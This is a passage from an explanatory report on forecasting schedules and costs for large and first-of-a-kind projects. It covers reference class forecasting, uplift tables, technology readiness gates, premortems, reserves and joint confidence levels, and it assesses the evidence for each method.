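4. Judge how well estimates of this kind predict results, as a correlation between 0 (no use at all) and 1 (perfect).
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, by more if the correlation is low.

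The last step uses the formula

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (estimate − class average)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation. Suppose a team expects to finish in 24 months, similar projects took 60 months on average, and the correlation between estimates and results is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 60 + 0.3 × (24 − 60), or about 49 months. If the correlation were 0, the best forecast would be the class average of 60 months, whatever the team thought.

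Forecasters should move an unusual estimate towards the average, because error probably explains part of the difference. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who finds a novel more impressive than 95% of similar books and so expects its sales to be in the top 5%. Sales depend on many things an editor cannot see, so the book will probably sell less well than the editor expects.

The first step often involves a compromise. The editor could compare the novel with all hardback novels, which are numerous but very varied, or with the same author's earlier books, which are more alike but may be too few to show the range of possible results. Books on the same topic may be a reasonable middle ground.

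The correlation in step four should ideally come from a record of past estimates and results. Without one, an analyst can ask how often the expert would correctly predict which of two cases has the higher result. If the expert would be right with probability *p*, Kahneman and Tversky use 2*p* − 1 as a rough substitute for the correlation, so 65% accuracy gives 0.3. This shortcut corrects the estimate too much. If estimates and results follow normal distributions, 65% accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.45, and the corrected estimate would be 44 months instead of 49.

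### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that estimates vary as much from project to project as results do, and that they are right on average. Without those assumptions, the correction is

average result + ρ × (spread of results / spread of estimates) × (estimate − average estimate)

where the spreads are standard deviations. If results vary twice as much as estimates, a month's difference between two estimates means twice as much. The team's corrected figure is then 38 months instead of 49, as long as estimates are still right on average.

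The assumption about averages is harder to defend, given the planning fallacy. Suppose the earlier teams expected to take 36 months on average and took 60. The new team's estimate of 24 months is only 12 months below the average estimate, and with equal spreads the corrected figure is 60 + 0.3 × (24 − 36), or about 56 months.

The thesis students in Buehler's experiment predicted they would take 34 days on average but took 55.5, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. The simple formula would have raised the average prediction only to 39 days, removing less than a quarter of the error. Forecasting the percentage overrun instead of the total time avoids this problem, because the average overrun of past projects already reflects the usual optimism.

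Kahneman and Tversky also correct the range around a forecast. Under standard assumptions, this range is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class, where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If the class has a standard deviation of 20 months, nine in ten of its projects took between 27 and 93 months. A correlation of 0.3 narrows that range by only 5%, so the team's forecast of 49 months has a range of 18 to 81. Halving the width would take a correlation of 0.87.

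People rarely give ranges this wide. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the right answer typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters did much better, probably because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon see the result, practice that frontier engineers seldom get.

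The two psychologists said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

### Reading an uplift from past overruns

Governments use a version called reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* explains the method's basis in psychology and notes that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. The British government was the first in Europe to require it for transport projects.

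The forecaster collects finished projects of the same type, calculates the percentage by which each overran its schedule, and sorts these overruns from smallest to largest. The sponsor then chooses an acceptable chance of being late. If that chance is 20%, the forecaster finds the overrun that 80% of past projects did not exceed and increases the new estimate by that percentage, called the uplift.

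*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects wrote for the British government, gives these figures for time, measured from the final decision to build:

| Type of project | Projects with schedule data | Uplift for a 50% chance of being on time | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% |
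| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% |
| Information technology | 1,318 | 0% | 58% |

A railway planned to take 60 months would need a deadline of 72 months for an even chance of finishing on time, and 97 months for an 80% chance.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) keeps all five original steps, but in practice forecasters often leave out the expert's judgement of the particular project. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), for example, starts by assuming that a project will do no better and no worse than similar ones, though it allows for later adjustments.

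Applying the same uplift to every project assumes that all estimates are equally reliable. If past teams typically took 1.67 times as long as they expected, a team that expects to take 24 months gets a forecast of 40 months, compared with 56 from the fuller formula. An unusually short estimate is more likely than most to omit something, for the same reason that the lowest of five bids is usually too low. The standard uplift therefore tends to be too small for projects with unusually short estimates.

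### How accurate the corrected estimates are

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method. Most of the tests they describe favour it, but many are small and nearly all concern cost. The table gives a selection:

| Projects tested | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 420 public buildings in Turkey | Cost | More accurate than the usual estimates, especially before design |
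| 107 British and American projects | Cost | British forecasts with uplifts were more accurate than American simulations |
| 110 transport projects in Iceland | Cost | No clear benefit, because existing forecasts were already good |
| 9 American nuclear plants being dismantled | Cost | Sometimes worse than the usual methods at moderate levels of confidence, but better at high ones |
| 1 large public project in Denmark | Cost | No improvement |

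The Turkish study, *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects' Costs*, is one of the better tests. It used 316 of the buildings to set up the competing methods and the other 104 to check them. Reference class forecasting and regression generally came closest to the final costs. But the 104 buildings were much like the 316, and a frontier project would not be.

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that reference class forecasting predicted project duration more accurately than simulation or forecasts based on progress so far. Cantarelli and colleagues say that this comparison used a single construction project, and that the method was more accurate only when the reference class was similar enough to that project.

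A less favourable result comes from an Australian road authority, which set its contingencies partly from past results. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, compared its projects with two other groups:

| How estimators set the contingency | Projects | Average cost against estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges based on past results | 36 | 9.7% under | 14.5% | 17% |
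| A fixed percentage | 38 | 3.9% over | 10.1% | 11% |
| A simulation of individual risks | 11 | 3.5% under | 6.0% | 7% |

The last column combines the average error and the scatter by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The authority's estimates were further from the actual cost on average than those made with a fixed percentage, and no less scattered. Liu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the authority's method was more accurate, because projects that used it were less likely to go over budget.

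This is weak evidence against the method, however, because the authority used a mixture of methods and the three groups built different things. The fixed-percentage figures also came from a survey that only one in five project managers answered, and managers with embarrassing overruns may have been less willing to reply.

An early British use of the method shows that even a cautious forecast can be much too low. In 2004 reviewers examined a plan for an Edinburgh tram line with a base cost of £256 million and a contingency of £64 million. *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to fusion power plant cost estimates* (Brown, Lux and Cowan, 2023) reports that the reviewers calculated that £400 million would give an 80% chance of staying within budget. The tram opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. One project in five should exceed an 80% forecast, so a single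 failure does not refute the method. The reviewers had warned that the uplifts were probably too small, because they came from estimates made at the decision to build, a stage the tram had not yet reached.

More accurate forecasts do not guarantee better decisions. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydroelectric dams financed by the World Bank, in which realistic cost estimates would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building. Overall, the dams' economic performance would not have improved.

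*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, Themsen's study of the Danish case, argues that bias is an unavoidable part of making an estimate, so attempts to remove it are futile. "Futile" seems too strong given the Turkish results, but planners can work around an uplift. If they know that a reviewer will add 40% and they want approval for a 60-month project, they can submit a plan for 43 months, and the uplift then won't correct for their bias.

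### Choosing a class for something new

The choice of reference class can change the corrected estimate greatly, even for ordinary projects. In the British government's figures, IT projects worldwide need an uplift of 58% for an 80% chance of being on time, but the 36 British ones need 140%. A British IT project planned to take 24 months would therefore need 38 months based on the first class and 58 based on the second. The British class is the closer match, but 36 projects are too few to show precisely how long the slowest fifth take.

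Choosing a reference class is much harder for a frontier project, which has no obvious one. Britain's STEP programme, which aims to build a prototype fusion power plant, cannot use the record of earlier fusion plants because there are none. Its managers instead commissioned a class of more than 250 large projects from several industries. The result is confidential, but Brown and colleagues checked it against a few public examples and found an average cost uplift of 118%. That figure may be unreliable, because they say the sample was too small, and elsewhere in the paper they describe a rise from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion as an increase of 128%, when it is 28%.

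Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, report that fusion forecasts still rely on mixed reference classes of nuclear plants, scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. They question how well the risks of one field carry over to another, but see no other practical way to base the correction on data.

#### The nuclear waste study

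The most detailed public attempt to justify such a class is *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), also by Oxford Global Projects. It concerns Switzerland's planned underground store for radioactive waste. The plant operators had allowed a contingency of 23%. The study's client, a Swiss energy foundation, had already called for 100%.

The researchers looked at 77 waste stores around the world but had usable cost data for only 22, so they considered adding nuclear power plants, which face similar regulation, and underground mines, which involve similar digging. They had planned to use only first-generation power plants, the closest match for a new kind of project, but used plants of every generation after finding that overruns had not fallen over time.

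| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Median cost overrun | Projects with schedule data | Median schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | 194 | 68% | 177 | 40% |
| Stores for high-level waste | 11 | 40% | 14 | 41% |
| Stores for less radioactive waste | 11 | 73% | 9 | 40% |
| Mines 100 to 300 metres deep | 11 | 33% | 8 | 50% |
| Mines over 300 metres deep | 20 | 0% | 15 | 50% |

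The researchers decided which project types to pool using a Wilcoxon test, which ranks all the overruns and checks whether one type tends to rank higher than another. They pooled waste stores and power plants because the two showed no significant difference in cost or schedule overruns (p ≥ 0.43). Mines had significantly smaller cost overruns. Their schedule overruns were not significantly different (p = 0.57), but for consistency the researchers left mines out of both the cost and schedule classes.

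The final class contains 216 projects for cost and 200 for time:

| Chance of staying within the new figure | Uplift for time | Uplift for cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 104% | 202% |
| 90% | 145% | 281% |
| 95% | 163% | 427% |

The operators' 23% contingency would have been enough for 28% of the past projects. The Swiss plan allows about 30 years between the decision to build and the opening of the store. With the uplifts for time, it would have to allow 42 years for an even chance of opening on schedule and 61 years for an 80% chance.

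The argument for pooling is weaker than the p-values make it look, because a test on small groups can easily miss a real difference. With 11 projects in each of two groups, a typical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the averages are roughly 1.2 standard deviations apart. The test found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of waste store, even though their median cost overruns were 40% and 73%.

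Pooling also let the power plants dominate the result, since they make up about 90% of the class. If waste stores behave differently, the combined figures would barely show it.

Three other weaknesses probably make the uplifts too small. Most of the 77 stores contributed no cost data, and the missing ones are likely to include unfinished or troubled projects. Overruns in the class also run from the decision to build, whereas the Swiss estimate dates from 2016 and the decision is not due until 2031. Finally, nobody knows how much contingency the past estimates contained. If they contained about as much as the Swiss one, the chance that the Swiss figure is enough falls from 28% to 3%.

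I trust the figures for time more than those for cost. Median schedule overruns are between 40% and 50% for all five types of project, while median cost overruns range from zero to 73%. Budzier's figures for other types of project, apart from the Olympics, have the same pattern. If schedule overruns vary less between fields than cost overruns do, a badly chosen reference class distorts a schedule forecast less than a cost forecast. But the uplift for an 80% chance of finishing on time still differs between fields, at 104% for the nuclear class and no more than 68% for any type in the British transport figures.

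According to the nuclear waste study, this method covers unknown unknowns because past results include delays that nobody had foreseen. Critics cited by Cantarelli and colleagues reply that nobody can model such problems in advance. RAND's study of pioneer plants suggests that the total effect of these problems can be predictable even when the individual problems are not. But evidence from a class of power plants cannot show whether that is true of an underground store designed to last for many thousands of years.

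### Broad classes and measured novelty

A broad reference class gives every project in it the same uplift, however new its technology. RAND's equation for pioneer plants instead predicts that the novel plant in the earlier example will cost 2.4 times its estimate and the standard plant 1.05 times. A class made up equally of the two types would put both at about 1.7 times their estimates, which is too low for the novel plant and too high for the standard one.

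Measuring novelty is better where the data exist, but an equation like RAND's needs data from dozens of finished projects in the same industry, some novel and some not. In fusion, Woodruff and colleagues widen the cost range according to the technology readiness level of each part. This is sensible, but nobody can check whether the ranges are wide enough until some fusion plants are finished.

Another option is to narrow the class. Servranckx and two co-workers interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar and then tested the method on 52 projects. Cantarelli and colleagues report that the forecasts became more accurate when the projects in a class had more properties in common, but less reliable because fewer projects were left.

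A forecaster does not have to choose between the two classes. The formula for correcting an estimate can also correct the average of a small class, by moving it towards the average of a larger one. The weight on the small class should be

*V* / (*V* + *s*²/*n*)

where *V* is the variance of the true averages of different types of project, *s* is the standard deviation within a type and *n* is the number of projects in the small class.

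For example, suppose a broad class of projects has an average slippage factor of 1.4, and the eight most similar projects in it averaged 2.0. If the standard deviation is 0.8 among projects of the same type and 0.3 among the averages for different types, the average of the eight gets a weight of 0.53, and the forecast is a slippage factor of about 1.7. With 50 similar projects instead of eight, the weight would rise to 0.88 and the forecast to 1.9. Several researchers have proposed similar methods, including some that give more weight to the most similar projects, but Cantarelli and colleagues found little evidence yet on how well they work.

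### What Hofstadter's law gets right

Hofstadter's law, a joke that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made in 1979, is that a task always takes longer than expected, even when one allows for Hofstadter's law. Taken literally, it is false, because a planner who allows enough time will finish early. Three quarters of the Australian road projects stayed within budgets that included an uplift.

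The law is right that a standard multiplier leaves many projects late, because the multiplier corrects the typical error without narrowing the spread of outcomes. Suppose a sponsor plans a nuclear project to take 60 months and adds the median uplift of 40%, promising 84 months. If the project is like others in the nuclear class, it still has a 50% chance of being late. It has a 20% chance of taking more than 122 months and a 5% chance of taking more than 158. It also has a 10% chance of finishing within 61 months, almost two years early.

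The sponsor could instead promise 122 months and accept a 20% chance of being late. But a date that far away may prevent a project worth doing, as in the study of dams. Even with that date, some projects would be extremely late, because the distribution has a long tail. The longest delay in the nuclear class was 2,200%. Only better information about the particular project can narrow the range.

### Whether added time gets used up

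Parkinson's law, from a 1955 essay by the historian C. Northcote Parkinson, is that work expands to fill the time available. If it applies to engineering projects, adding an uplift could make them take longer. Cantarelli and colleagues worry that a compromise uplift of 20% or 30% might be too small to cover a serious overrun but large enough to encourage people to ask for extra features. They treat the question as open and suggest starting with classroom experiments.

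The indirect evidence suggests that projects do not always use all the money or time they are given. The Australian road projects cost 9.7% less than their estimates on average, so they did not spend all of the added money. The Roman telescope launched about eight months before the later of NASA's two commitment dates.

Buehler's tutorial experiment hints that a more cautious forecast does not slow people down much. Students who linked the assignment to their past habits predicted that they would finish 1.5 days later than the first group predicted, but they finished only 0.2 days later. However, both groups had the same deadlines, and moving the deadline might have had a much larger effect than changing the forecast.

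The harm also grows as the promised date becomes more cautious. Suppose Parkinson's law held completely, so that no project finished before its promised date. For the 60-month nuclear project, interpolating between the study's percentiles gives an average loss of about 5 months if the sponsor promises 84 months, and about 30 months if the sponsor promises 122. A sponsor who wants to be 80% sure of the public date therefore has a good reason not to give the engineers all that time at the start.

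## Finding problems earlier and planning for the rest

Project teams can look for hidden work before it causes a delay and leave room in the plan for whatever they miss. Searching is usually cheap, but most experiments on it measure how many problems people list, not whether projects then finish closer to their planned dates.

### Where to look for knowable unknowns

Browning and Ramasesh, another management researcher, proposed a systematic search. They divide a project into six areas: the product, the work of making it, the people, their tools, the goals and the outside world. They then name six conditions that make hidden problems more likely:

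- complexity, when many parts affect each other
- complicatedness, when people find the project hard to understand, often because it is new to them
- dynamism, when things change quickly
- equivocality, when information is vague
- mindlessness, when people overlook weak or unwelcome signs
- pathologies, such as a habit of punishing people for bad news

Checking each condition in each area means looking in 36 places. On the Webb telescope project, someone checking for mindlessness in the work might have noticed that an inspector was taking a technician's word about test wiring.

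Browning lists eleven ways to search for problems, including independent reviews, checklists from past projects and long interviews with open-ended questions. When GAO interviewed people about the Las Vegas hospital, it found 11 risks missing from the official list. Browning also recommends rewarding people who report problems, because many managers think a project with no listed risks is safer than a similar one with 100.

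It is hard to know when to stop searching for problems. Browning suggests stopping if a reasonable search of all 36 places finds nothing, and continuing while problems keep turning up. The Good–Turing estimate for crash logs could make this rule more exact. If 14 interviewees mention risks 60 times in all, and nine risks come up only once, about 15% of further mentions should concern new risks. This estimate leaves out problems that people like those interviewed wouldn't know to mention.

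Kim (2012), in *Characterizing unknown unknowns*, agrees with Browning that many supposed unknown unknowns could have been identified. But Browning does not compare projects that used the method with projects that did not, so we don't know how many months it saves. One reader objected that a system can fail even when every component works as intended, and that examining the parts separately would miss such failures. Browning replied that the method also examines how the parts affect each other.

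### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts this with an ordinary review, in which the team asks what might go wrong. Team members each write down reasons alone, including any they would normally leave unsaid out of politeness, then take turns sharing them. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had previously been silent said that a program for planning air campaigns would run too slowly on laptops in the field.

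Klein wrote that imagining a failure has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the 1989 experiment behind this figure came up with about 30% more reasons, but that the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons.

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* provides better evidence. According to Collins, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes. Experts who did not know which method each team had used found more creative and plausible risks in the premortem teams' lists than in the brainstorming teams' lists. The premortem teams also identified more of the serious problems that the real project's planners had missed.

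Premortems also make people less confident. In an experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. But when the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar initial drop among students who assessed a cybersecurity plan.

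Lower confidence does not always lead to a more modest plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams working on year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their projects might fail and 16.7 remedies. They often cited excessive complexity, but few simplified their games.

Peabody's thesis, *Improving Planning*, measured how well teams carried out their plans. Fifty-two Army cadets, working in teams, completed six field exercises, half of them after a premortem and half after a standard military review. The teams committed fewer fouls after premortems but did not finish faster.

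None of these experiments tested whether a premortem makes a forecast date more accurate, and related studies give reasons for doubt. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked people to describe how a task might go badly and found that they largely ignored these descriptions when predicting when they would finish. In four experiments that Jørgensen reports in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, identifying more risks sometimes made software professionals more optimistic about the effort they would need, perhaps because listing a risk made them feel they had dealt with it.

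A premortem is still worth an hour of a team's time, but the team should turn each serious risk it identifies into a change to the plan, such as an extra test or a wider range for a task's duration.

### Splitting a task into parts

Splitting a task into parts reminds people of steps they would otherwise forget. In 2004 the psychologists Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that people predicted longer times for everyday tasks, such as formatting a document, if they listed the parts first. *Backward planning* tested a related method, in which people start from the finished task and work back. In all four experiments, people who planned backwards predicted later completion than those who planned forwards, and in the one experiment that tested accuracy, their predictions were also less biased.

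These were small, familiar tasks, and people cannot list a step they have never heard of. Splitting also corrects random errors better than it corrects optimism. Suppose a planner divides a job into ten equal parts and estimates each with an independent error of 50%. The errors partly cancel, leaving an error of about 16% in the total. But if the planner also underestimates every part by 20%, the total will still be 20% too low, however many parts there are.

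### Proving the technology before setting a date

A maturity gate is a rule that a project cannot commit to a date or enter full development until its technologies reach a chosen readiness level. American auditors have long recommended level 6 or 7, which means engineers have tested a prototype in realistic conditions.

The US military often starts programmes before all their technologies are mature, as it did with 18 of the 40 on its rapid track. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that nine programmes that began with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them, and that some programmes are ending without a weapon that troops can use. In 2026 GAO recommended that the Department of Defense require mature technologies at the start or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

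These counts don't show how much time a gate would save. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the delays of 28 NASA programmes that had started at different levels. For each programme, they averaged the readiness levels of its components, weighted by cost, and rounded down. They then fitted a curve to the average delay at each level:

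average delay = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × readiness level)

The delay is a fraction of the planned duration, so each extra level cuts it by about 43%. They also calculated how much time a programme should add to its schedule to have an 80% chance of finishing within the extended schedule. The last column of the table shows the result of their method at every level.

| Readiness level at the start | Average delay observed | Average delay on the curve | Extra time for an 80% chance |
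|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 132% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 43% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 24% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 14% |

Some delay is to be expected at low technology readiness levels because more work remains. Kenley and El-Khoury (2012) point out in *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* that a technology at level 3 still faces the risks of every step up to level 9, while one at level 7 faces only those of the last two.

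The numbers are much less certain than the pattern. The curve explains 94% of the variation in five averages, not in the 28 individual programmes, and at every level at least one programme finished almost on time. In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, Conrow (2011) re-examined some of the claims, but used the same 28 programmes rather than new data.

The extra time in the last column is probably too short. Dubos and colleagues estimated the standard deviation at each level as a quarter of the range between the smallest and largest delays. That rule suits larger samples. With about six programmes at each level, the range of normally distributed delays averages only 2.5 standard deviations. Dividing the range by 2.5 instead of 4 raises the extra time from 43% to 51% at level 6, and from 132% to 158% at level 4. The normal distribution also leaves out the long tail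 that delays usually have.

Averaging can also hide one immature part. If 90% of a spacecraft's cost goes on components at level 8 and 10% on a sensor at level 3, the average is 7.5, which counts as level 7. The sensor could still delay the whole mission.

### Is mature technology the cause or just a sign of an easier project?

Projects with mature technology may also be smaller and less ambitious, or have more experienced managers. If so, they would have shorter delays even if maturity itself made no difference. Dubos and colleagues acknowledge that complexity and managers' experience may matter too, but their data cannot separate these effects from that of maturity.

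Weapon programmes show a similar but narrower link. In *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) found that programmes meeting GAO's standard for mature technology had smaller schedule changes but no less cost growth. Programmes with mature designs, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, had both smaller schedule changes and less cost growth. The lack of a link between technology maturity and cost is surprising, since RAND found that new technology raised costs in pioneer plants. Katz's dissertation found no evidence that meeting the Department of Defense's own guidance on maturity made any difference. These comparisons have the same selection problem, since harder programmes may also take longer to complete their drawings.

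A gate can also reduce the reported overrun without bringing the delivery date forward. Suppose a spacecraft needs three years of work on a new sensor and then five years of construction. Managers who commit to a schedule at the start might allow one year for the sensor and promise delivery in six years. The project would take eight, giving a slippage factor of 1.33. With a gate, they would finish the sensor first, then promise five years and take five. The slippage factor would fall to 1, but the customer would still wait eight years.

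A gate speeds up delivery only if it prevents enough rework, such as redesigning a half-built spacecraft around a sensor that turns out too heavy. It can delay delivery if it holds up work that could safely have gone ahead. In *System Acquisition Strategies*, another RAND study, Perry, Smith and colleagues (1971) argued that the military should finish developing a weapon before starting production. They concluded from European programmes and unusual American ones that this would delay the weapon's entry into service only slightly. Those programmes also differed from normal American ones in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

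### Prototypes and pilot plants

A prototype lets engineers find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Perry and colleagues recommended building austere early prototypes to show that the system performs as intended, and leaving detailed production design and proof of reliability until later. They expected this to reveal most technical problems at a fraction of the usual cost. Engineers would still have to find reliability problems afterwards.

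For a chemical process, engineers can test each new step separately or build an integrated pilot plant, a small version of the whole process with every step connected. IPA's *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry* gives four features that make an integrated plant more necessary:

- many continuously linked steps
- several commercially unproven steps
- a stream that recycles material within the process
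- solid raw materials, which can block or wear away equipment and vary from batch to batch

Recycling shows why testing steps separately can mislead. Suppose each pass through a process adds one unit of an impurity, and 95% of all the impurity present returns for the next pass. The amount builds up towards

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 units

An engineer who tests a single pass sees one unit, a twentieth of what the finished plant must handle. Even an integrated plant reaches only eight units after ten passes, and needs nearly 60 passes to come within 5% of the final level. The pilot plant therefore has to run long enough to approach that level, on raw materials like those the finished plant will use.

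IPA, a consultancy that studies industrial projects, says that skipping an integrated pilot plant when the process needs one often leads to long start-ups and expensive repairs. Some owners abandoned their plants without making anything they could sell. IPA draws on more than 1,000 projects that used new technology, and its four features resemble the causes of trouble in RAND's pioneer plants. But IPA sells workshops on this subject and does not publish the thresholds at which it thinks an integrated pilot plant becomes necessary. Companies that skip a pilot plant may also be careless in other ways, which would make pilot plants look more useful than they are.

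Pilot plants take time and money, and they cannot reveal faults that appear only at full scale.

### Reserves for the project and for headquarters

The National Academies' *Readiness to Proceed for First-of-a-Kind Projects* advises the US Department of Energy to set larger reserves for frontier projects than for ordinary ones. Managers who set the reserve at the usual level have to keep revising the baseline. The report also recommends having separate teams make two cost estimates, one from the details of the work and one from statistics on other projects. A large gap between the estimates is a sign that the cost is very uncertain.

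A shared reserve can be smaller than the total of separate reserves for each task. Suppose ten tasks follow one another, and their durations are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one month. Giving every task enough reserve for an 80% chance of finishing on time takes 8.4 months in total. If the tasks are independent, a shared reserve of 2.7 months gives the whole chain the same chance. With NASA's suggested correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the shared reserve needs to be 5.1 months.

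GAO explains that NASA's project managers can give their share of the reserve to whichever task needs it. Holding the rest at headquarters makes managers less tempted to treat it as ordinary working time. Sharing reserves across projects works better for money than for time, because headquarters can move unspent money between projects but not unused months.

Reserve months are expensive if the project uses them, because it must keep paying its staff. A year at Webb's spending rate would cost about $416 million. Reserves also fail when surprises are larger than planners assumed.

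### A joint confidence level for cost and schedule

A project can meet its date by overspending, so a high chance of finishing on time means little if the budget is unrealistic. Since 2009 NASA has normally set the baselines of large projects at a 70% joint confidence level, meaning a 70% chance of meeting both the date and the budget.

Analysts assign costs to the tasks in the schedule. Some costs are fixed, and others, such as salaries, grow when a task runs late. Each run of the simulation produces a finish date and a total cost, and the analysts look for a date and a budget such that 70% of the runs meet both. Many combinations qualify, because a larger budget can make up for an earlier date.

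Separately choosing a date and a budget that each have a 70% chance of being met is not enough to give a 70% chance of meeting both. If cost and time were independent, the chance of meeting both would be only 49%. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 56%, assuming normal distributions. It would reach 70% only if cost and time always rose and fell together.

The method takes a lot of analysts' time, and it fails when they leave out important risks or make their ranges too narrow. Adding one loose-fastener problem to Webb's simulation moved its 70% date by seven months. Of the four projects NASA completed during GAO's 2026 review, three finished at least 2.8 years after their original baseline dates. If each project had truly had a 70% chance of meeting its date, and the projects were independent, three or more would miss only about 8% of the time. Four projects are too few to judge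 the method, but delays that long suggest the estimates allowed too little for surprises.

### Developing rival designs in parallel

Instead of allowing time for a design to fail, a sponsor can develop two and use whichever is ready first. The benefit depends on how uncertain the designs are. The table assumes that each design's development time is independent and lognormal, with a median of 24 months:

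| Sigma | Average time with one design | Average time until the first of two is ready | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24.8 months | 21.3 months | 3.5 months |
| 0.5 | 27.2 months | 19.7 months | 7.5 months |
| 1 | 39.6 months | 19.0 months | 20.6 months |

Paying two teams to save a few months is rarely worthwhile for familiar work. When the work is very uncertain, though, a second design can halve the average time, mainly because the two designs are unlikely to both run extremely late. The time saved shrinks if both depend on the same untested material or supplier.

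A sponsor can stop paying for one of the two designs before the project ends. The National Academies advise developing alternatives until at least one has succeeded, and including the date of the final choice in the schedule. Perry and colleagues thought austere early development would often make a second team affordable.

Hiring two companies to build crew capsules spared NASA a longer delay. SpaceX was more than three years late, but if NASA had hired only Boeing, it would have waited nine years beyond the original date. One success is not enough to tell how often a second design repays its cost, and the National Academies offer advice on the subject but no data on results.

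### Releasing a limited version first

A team can also deliver a basic product on time and add the rest later. GAO calls the basic version a minimum viable product and recommends removing any immature technology that would delay it. Development of that technology continues separately, and a later version can include it. Few of the weapon programmes GAO reviewed reported having such a product or starting to develop one, so there is little evidence yet of how much time this approach saves the military.

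The approach suits software, which engineers can update cheaply after release. It is much harder to use for a chemical plant. IPA says every attempt it has recorded to build a commercial plant first and fix the faults later led to extraordinary costs and delays, abandonment or accidents. Early release also fails if the basic version is not useful, as with the Army headsets that went into storage.

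Later versions cost extra because of redesign and repeated tests. Managers also need to define the basic version before work begins, because otherwise they can make any late project look on time by removing whatever is unfinished. The National Academies warn against cutting a project's scope to meet its baseline.

### How to state the date

A forecast given as a single date doesn't show how uncertain it is. Suppose engineers plan for a spacecraft to take 60 months, and its technologies average level 6. The curve Dubos and colleagues fitted, with the wider spread calculated earlier, gives it a 20% chance of launching within 64 months, 50% within 77 and 80% within 91. The forecaster could instead take these figures from a reference class. Either way, the sponsor should say which date it is committing to and the chance of meeting it.

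Sometimes one event accounts for most of the uncertainty in a schedule. Suppose a new cooling system has a 70% chance of passing its test, and the project will take 72 months if it passes and 96 if it fails. The average is about 79 months, which is seven months too long if the system passes and 17 months too short if it fails. Giving both estimates and the date of the test is more useful.

The sponsor should also decide in advance what will make it revise the forecast. Suitable triggers include:

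- a failed test of an important part
- a technology that misses its readiness level by an agreed date
- a delay to an earlier step on which delivery depends
- a project that uses up its reserve faster than it completes its work

NASA's rule for replans is one such trigger, but earlier warnings give managers more time to respond. A rule requiring a new forecast whenever progress dropped below 80% of plan would probably have prompted one before most of Webb's postponements, because the project was falling so far behind its list of tasks. Such a rule would also prevent a practice GAO criticises in weapon programmes, which is delaying interim steps while leaving the delivery date unchanged.

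Each new forecast should appear next to the original, so that revisions do not hide the delay. A sponsor can then check its probabilities across many projects. If it gives each project a date with an 80% chance of being met, about one in five should miss it. If twenty independent projects in a row all met theirs, the dates would almost certainly be too cautious, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if the 80% figure were right.
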